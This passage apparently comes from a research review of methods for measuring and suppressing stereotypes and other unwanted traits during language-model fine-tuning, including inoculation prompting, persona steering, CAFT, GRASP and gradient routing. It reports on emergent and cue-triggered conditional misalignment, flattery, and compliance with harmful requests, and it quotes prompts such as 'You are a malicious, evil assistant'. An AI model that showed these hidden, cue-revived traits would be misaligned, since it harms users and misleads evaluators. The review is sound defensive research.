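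*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared 24 models on altruism. Models that more strongly linked positive words with helping others did not choose significantly more generously in 17 dilemmas (r = 0.22, p = 0.29). The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.19 to 0.57, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Many models also scored near the maximum on the word test, which left little variation in scores to compare with their choices. The study measured differences between models, whereas Bai and colleagues measured differences between prompts within one model.

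Together, these studies suggest that a word test can reveal an association but doesn't reliably show how much it affects a particular decision. They also suggest that post-training can affect models' decisions as well as what they say about stereotypes, because it seems to have kept the insurance stereotype out of GPT-4o's decisions.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to current models. The 2026 studies by Kondapally and colleagues and by Jia and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and the newest models Andric tested, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025. Newer models often reason at length before answering, which might reduce stereotyping. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reran Bai and colleagues' test with and without such reasoning and found a selective reduction in bias. In Jia and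 colleagues' study, DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 0.32 and its standard model 0.47, but the reasoning sometimes consisted of medical-sounding justifications for the stereotype.

### Which test shows that a profile is stable

Post-training appears to have nearly removed Llama 3 70B's stereotype about Black people when the two versions are compared only on direct questions, but to have made it much worse when they are compared only on word pairings. So whether debiasing appears to leave a bias profile unchanged depends on the tests used. A profile should test each association with more than one cue (a group word, a name, a dialect) and more than one kind of question (direct, about one person, comparing two people).

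Measuring embeddings instead does not avoid the problem. Bai and colleagues compared GPT-4's word association scores with scores from OpenAI's embedding models. The correlation was only 0.36 across prompts, but rose to 0.72 when they averaged the scores for each stereotype.

Tests before and after a correction also have to use exactly the same prompt. When Jia and colleagues added an instruction to be fair, DeepSeek-V3's association between a patient's race and compliance with treatment fell from 0.945 to 0.048, though the model's weights hadn't changed. A developer who added such an instruction while fine-tuning the model could easily misjudge which of the two had reduced the association.

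No set of prompts can cover every case. In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, Jessica Hullman (2024) argues that hidden biases are unsurprising because fine-tuning changes a model's responses only to certain kinds of input. She also doubts that developers could remove unwanted associations from responses to every possible prompt without disturbing others they want to keep, such as the one between women and yoga. She suggests judging a test partly by how likely its task is to come up in real use. For a hiring tool, that would mean having the model rank pairs of applications that differ only in dialect or name, before and after debiasing.

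## Training on harmful text while keeping a trait out of the model

Deleting stereotypes from training text works only as well as the tool that finds them, and it usually removes harmless sentences too. Several groups have instead kept the harmful text and changed what the model learns from it. If this worked for stereotypes, developers could keep a model's biases stable even when its training text changed. But most of the experiments have tested other traits, such as flattery, malice or dangerous knowledge.

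### Supplying the trait from outside

The one-parameter example at the start shows how such a method could work. Suppose that during training something other than θ already pushes the model towards "she" after "the nurse said". With c for the size of this push,

p = sigmoid(θ + c)

Training still stops when p reaches the 0.8 found in the text, which now requires θ + c = 1.39. If the push c is 1.39, a corrected model with θ = 0 already predicts the text as well as it can, so training doesn't change θ. When the developer removes the push, p is 0.5.

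The push has to be about the right size. With c = 0.5, θ settles at 0.89, and p is 0.71 after the push is removed. With c = 3, θ settles at −1.61 and p is 0.17, so the stereotype has reversed.

*Inoculation prompting* supplies the push with an instruction. Two groups developed it at the same time: Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*. It has three steps:

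1. Add an instruction to show the unwanted trait to every training example.
2. Fine-tune on these examples, leaving the answers as they were.
3. Use the model without the instruction.

In their simplest test, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model used both on unrelated questions. When the training examples included "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. It used capitals less than after ordinary fine-tuning, a side effect on a trait the researchers wanted to keep. Qwen2.5 7B did not show this side effect.

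They also tried to keep malice out of a model. Fine-tuning a chat model on insecure code can make it give hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this misalignment, and the model still learned to write insecure code. The instruction has to describe the trait, since a similar one about writing code, with no mention of flaws, did not help.

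One experiment by Wichers and colleagues involved an association structured like a stereotype. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. They reversed this pattern in the test data, so a model that had learned it would do badly. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambiance have higher ratings recovered most of the accuracy lost to the skewed data. Telling it instead that reviews about food have higher ratings worked much worse.

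In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on 24,000 persuasive but toxic Reddit replies. Four of five inoculation prompts made the model's replies less harassing than an instruction to be polite at the time of use did, and the replies became slightly more persuasive. None of the four settings they tested involved stereotypes about people.

Inoculation prompting can depend on small differences in wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked against flattery, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Prompts that bring out more of the trait before training tend to work better, and the correlation between the two ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four tests. This suggests a problem for stereotypes, because many chat models refuse to express them on request. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Inoculation Adapters* that inoculation prompting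 failed to keep hate speech out of a chat model whose safety training made it refuse the instruction.

### A trait that returns with the right cue

In the toy example c was fixed, but training can also change how strongly a real model responds to an instruction. Suppose c starts at 0 because the instruction has nothing to do with nurses, and training adjusts c and θ by the same amount at every step. Each ends at 0.69, so the probability of "she" is 0.8 with the instruction and 0.67 without it. The association looks weaker without the instruction only because the model has tied part of it to the instruction.

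In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that real models do something similar, and one of their examples is a gender stereotype. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, a framing that Tan and colleagues regard as a kind of inoculation. When asked for its thoughts on gender roles, the model answered that people vary more within each group than between them. But it answered "Women belong in the kitchen" when the question came with a note about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes.

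That answer is one example, and the study did not score answers for stereotypes. Across all eight test questions, the share of misaligned answers was close to zero with ordinary prompts and 7.1% with the teaching note. In GPT-4o the effect was far smaller, at 0.3%.

A cue can bring back the trait without asking for it. In another test, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that can make it claim to be Hitler, and added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. This mostly stopped the claims under ordinary prompts. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%, compared with 31% in models that had never been inoculated. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in models from some training runs.

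*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried an invented word as the cue, and the misaligned behaviour still appeared when the word was absent. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) suggests a possible reason, though its evidence is correlational. In Qwen2.5 models, prompts that revived a suppressed behaviour produced internal activity similar to that during the inoculated training, and this similarity predicted the revival better than shared wording did.

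If a bias profile is measured only with ordinary prompts, its stereotype scores could stay the same after training even if the model has learned to produce the stereotype when a prompt resembles the harmful text.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, reduced the problem by leaving the inoculation prompt off some examples. They picked the 5% of examples they were sure did not show the unwanted trait, gave these a variety of ordinary prompts, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. The other examples kept the inoculation prompt. On average across six combinations of model and trait, with traits such as flattery and dangerous medical advice, this method led to less of the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts than standard inoculation did, and it preserved more of the wanted trait.

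Letting harmful examples into the clean set made the method noticeably worse, but inoculating harmless ones did little damage. Although none of the six tests involved stereotypes, this result would favour a strict stereotype detector that accepts only sentences very likely to be clean, even if it rejects many good ones. This is easier than finding every stereotype in a corpus.

### Steering the model during training

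*Preventative steering*, which Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, supplies the push inside the model. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a written description of a trait and compares the model's internal activity in answers that show the trait with its activity in answers that don't:

v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

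This difference is called a *persona vector*, v. During fine-tuning, the developer adds a multiple of it to the activity h at one layer, giving h + cv, and stops adding it once training is over. As in the toy example, the addition already shifts the model towards the trait, so fitting the training text requires less change to the weights in that direction.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested this on text full of flattery and text full of made-up facts. Ordinary fine-tuning on these texts raised the traits from between 4% and 34% to between 89% and 100%. The table shows what remained with the strongest steering (c = 3), and how often the models complied with harmful requests, which the steering did not target:

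| Model | Flattery, with steering | Made-up facts, with steering | Harmful requests met after training on made-up facts, without → with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Steering therefore kept out only part of each trait, and for made-up facts it changed the untargeted behaviour much more than the trait itself. A developer who checked only general ability would have missed this side effect, because scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering got stronger.

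It is less clear whether this is a side effect of steering. The training text seems to have made the models much more willing to meet harmful requests, and steering may have just prevented that. Tang and colleagues did not measure the compliance rate before any fine-tuning, which would be needed to find out. Steering against flattery had smaller effects, and their direction varied by test. In Qwen2.5 14B, one test showed no change, a second showed slightly fewer unsafe answers, and a third showed a rise from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

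Riché and colleagues replace the vector with a small set of added weights, which they call an *inoculation adapter*. They train these weights on text that shows only the unwanted trait, then freeze them and attach them while they train a second set on the mixed text. Afterwards they discard the first set.

Their hate speech test comes closest to social prejudice. The training answers combined hate speech, which the researchers wanted to keep out of the model, with capital letters, which they wanted it to learn. The adapters suppressed the hate speech. Preventative steering apparently did too, since it worked in two of three such tests and only adapters had any effect in the third. Hate speech is far more blatant than an association between "nurse" and "she", and the test did not include a bias profile.

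Across nine tests, adapters were better on average than inoculation prompting or steering at keeping the wanted trait while suppressing the unwanted one, but the margins of error were wide. The basic version also left fewer accidental cues, presumably because it used no prompt that the model could tie the trait to. It suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly than prompting or steering did, but it also kept less of the wanted one.

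### Blocking one direction of change

*Concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT), from Casademunt and colleagues (2025), does the opposite of steering. It projects the direction for the unwanted concept out of the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, so training cannot reduce the model's errors by using that direction. The developer removes the projection after fine-tuning, whereas a projection used to correct a finished model has to stay on for the correction to last.

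Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, argue that CAFT removes too much, because the model may need the concept for its task. Their method, GRASP, leaves the concept where it is and blocks only new changes to how the model uses it:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and record how much each weight matrix changed.
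2. Find the strongest single pattern in that change. It consists of an input direction v and an output direction u, each of length 1.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model, start again from the original, and remove that pattern from every training step.

If g is the matrix of changes that a training step would make, the step becomes

g − (uᵀgv) uvᵀ

The number uᵀgv measures how much of the pattern is in g. Suppose g has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3), and u and v both point along the first axis. Then uᵀgv is 0.9. The formula changes that entry to 0 and leaves the other three alone, so the original model's value in that position does not change.

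Their test on political opinions shows what such a method can do and what it costs. They took 3,407 posts about personal finance from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B to give financial advice. They then measured how often it gave right-leaning answers on 600 prompts about subjects such as immigration and gun control, and rated its financial advice from 0 to 5:

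| Model | Right-leaning answers | Quality of financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 33.6% | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.3% | 0.77 |
| A version of CAFT | 45.9% | 0.87 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then projection during use | 41.6% | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 39.7% | 0.99 |

Ordinary fine-tuning moved the model 13.7 points to the right on subjects the posts did not cover. GRASP reduced this to 6.1 points. With 600 answers, each share has a standard error of about 2 points, so GRASP's improvement over ordinary fine-tuning is probably real, but its lead over projection during use could be due to chance.

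Gilligan-Lee and colleagues emphasise that GRASP also improved the advice, but it did so only relative to ordinary fine-tuning. The original model gave better advice than any of the fine-tuned ones and had not drifted, so on these two measures it would have been best not to train on the posts at all. A fairer test of what is lost by using GRASP would use text from which the model could learn something useful.

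GRASP did better on insecure code. After ordinary fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model, 4.0% of its coherent answers were misaligned. With GRASP, none were, and the coding score fell from 93.9 to 92.3. For two versions of CAFT, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues quote misalignment rates of 0.5% and 2.4%, with coding scores of 84.8 and 87.3. Riché and colleagues also found CAFT weaker on average than prompting, steering or adapters. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), CAFT only modestly reduced the traces that fine-tuning text leaves in a model's activations. None of these three comparisons included a test for stereotypes about gender, race or religion.

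GRASP may also have trouble finding a stereotype. Its proof assumes that the model gives the unwanted trait a much lower probability than the task, so that the trait causes most of the change in the weights. A chat model gives malicious coding a low probability, but pretraining has already taught it to associate nurses with women, so another sentence with that pairing would hardly change the weights. A debiased model would give the stereotype a low probability, but even then one pronoun contributes little to the total change. A developer would probably have to supply the direction by hand, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with "she" and "he".

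### Confining a trait to parts that can be deleted

Another approach lets the model learn the trait, but only in a part of the network that the developer later removes. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) does this by controlling which parameters each piece of text can change. The model processes all text normally. When training works backwards through the network to adjust the parameters, a mask multiplies the adjustments by 1 where learning is allowed and by 0 where it is not.

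They tested it on a small model, with 28 million parameters, that learned from children's stories. They wanted it to handle all stories well except those that mention forests, trees or woodland, which made up 20% of the text:

1. **Expand.** Add extra neurons to some layers.
2. **Route.** Train from scratch, steering what the model learns from selected words in the forest stories into the extra neurons.
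3. **Ablate.** Delete those neurons, then train very briefly on the other stories to repair any damage.

When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this method removed the ability better than every alternative they tried, including deleting the labelled stories before training. The reason seems to be an effect they call *absorption*, in which a region of the network that specialises in something also picks up related material that nobody labelled. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to one position in its internal activity, and the words most closely tied to that position afterwards included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

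Absorption would be useful for stereotypes because detectors miss so many of them. But a region trained on sentences that link "nurse" with "she" might also absorb the legitimate link between "queen" and "she", and deleting the region would then weaken both. This side effect would be simple to measure, but these experiments were about stories and place names.

Later versions change where the masks apply. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) masks the changes to the parameters instead of the signals passing between layers, which disturbs the rest of training less and lets less of the unwanted material leak into other parameters. It also trains on harmless text with the removable part switched off, so that the model learns to do without it. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) uses a related design to isolate text that a model has memorized. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the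 idea to models that divide their work among many sub-networks, and moves hazardous knowledge into a few that a developer can remove.

These methods suit knowledge that appears in recognisable documents, such as instructions for making weapons. If Yahia and colleagues are right that models learn stereotypes as ordinary word pairings, there may be no recognisable set of documents to route.

### Later training without the method

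A literature search found no experiment in which researchers protected a model from a trait and then trained it again on the same harmful text without the protection. The toy example suggests that the protection would not last. Training with c = 1.39 leaves θ at 0, the same value a direct correction would give, so further training on the same text without the push would bring the association back as quickly as it would after a direct correction.

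Protection can weaken during training even while the method is in use. Wichers and colleagues report that, in early experiments on toxic replies and on cheating in code, inoculation prompting worked less well over longer training. They suspect that training gradually overrides the model's understanding of the instruction. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tried a variant of GRASP that blocks a direction found from labelled answers. Misaligned answers rose from 0.6% after one pass through the insecure code to 3.3% after two, apparently because the model learned the trait along other directions. When GRASP found the directions itself, the rate stayed at 0 through three passes.

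Later training on harmless text seems to help. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Misaligned answers almost disappeared under ordinary prompts, and fell to 0.41% when the prompt asked for the answer in the form of code. These models had not been through inoculation, so the result shows how well later training hides a trait but gives little evidence of how long inoculation protects a model.

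### Can toxic text make toxicity easier to correct?

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that some harmful text in pretraining can help. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) had found that filtering out toxic text made a model less likely to write it but also worse at recognising it. Li and colleagues suspected that a model trained on filtered text would be harder to correct, because it would have no clear internal direction for toxicity.

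They first checked the idea on a tiny model that had to represent more features than it had dimensions, so the features' directions had to overlap. They measured a feature's overlap as its largest absolute cosine with any other feature. A feature that was rare in the training data overlapped more than the rest, and adding more examples of it lowered its overlap towards the average. As with the gender and moral directions earlier, removing a feature disturbs the others less when it overlaps less with them.

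They then pretrained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of filtered web text, adding posts from 4chan, an unmoderated forum, until these made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They trained each mixture twice. To correct the models, they tried a prompt, several kinds of fine-tuning, and steering, which shifts the activity of 30 attention heads away from toxicity during use. The table compares no 4chan text with 10%, the share that worked best with steering. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and a higher loss means that the model predicts ordinary text less well:

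| Correction | ToxiGen, 0% → 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% → 10% | Loss, 0% → 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 → 49.5 | 31.2 → 46.1 | 2.60 → 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 → 29.1 | 31.0 → 24.8 | 2.62 → 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 → 16.3 | 24.8 → 20.1 | 2.63 → 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 → 8.2 | 20.4 → 14.3 | 2.72 → 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 → 2.6 | 13.3 → 7.1 | 2.88 → 3.23 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 → 27.5 | 29.7 → 13.0 | 2.71 → 2.73 |

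Without correction, the model trained on data that included 4chan was more toxic than the model trained on clean text, but any of these corrections made it the less toxic of the two.

Some of the steering results look better than they are, because the same steering did more damage to the model trained on 4chan text than to the one trained without it. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61, so it gave the correct next token only about 54% of its former probability on average. Comparing models with similar losses is fairer. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model with medium steering (loss 2.85) had a toxicity score of 8.2, while the other model with strong steering (loss 2.88) had a score of 19.8. On RealToxicityPrompts, their scores were 14.3 and 13.3, so the advantage disappeared. The results for weak steering and preference training are more convincing, since both methods reduced toxicity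 on both tests and hardly raised the loss.

There are reasons to doubt that adding stereotyped text would help in the same way. Li and colleagues started from a corpus with most of its toxic text already removed, and results from their tiny model suggest that exposure helps with rare features. Stereotypes about nurses and engineers are common in ordinary web text, so a model has probably seen plenty of them. A single direction may also capture toxicity, a fairly uniform quality of tone, more easily than a whole bias profile. Li and colleagues leave other traits to future work.

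Adding 4chan posts could also make the profile worse in ways that a toxicity score would not show. In Trhlik and colleagues' experiments, rewriting toxic sentences politely did little to reduce stereotyping. Similarly, a model steered away from insults might still repeat the forum's claims about women or Muslims in polite language. ToxiGen includes prompts about 13 demographic groups, but the score measures how toxic the continuation is, so it could miss a politely worded stereotype.

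Sun and colleagues reduced a chat model's biased answers by strengthening its representation of race. This supports the more hopeful view, because it suggests that a model can sometimes avoid a stereotype more easily when it represents the group clearly. But they did this without adding any stereotyped text.

Exposure to toxic text also makes a failed correction more harmful. Before correction, the model pretrained with 10% toxic text scored 49.5 on ToxiGen, compared with 41.4 for the model pretrained on clean text. If later fine-tuning undid the correction, users would be left with the more toxic model.
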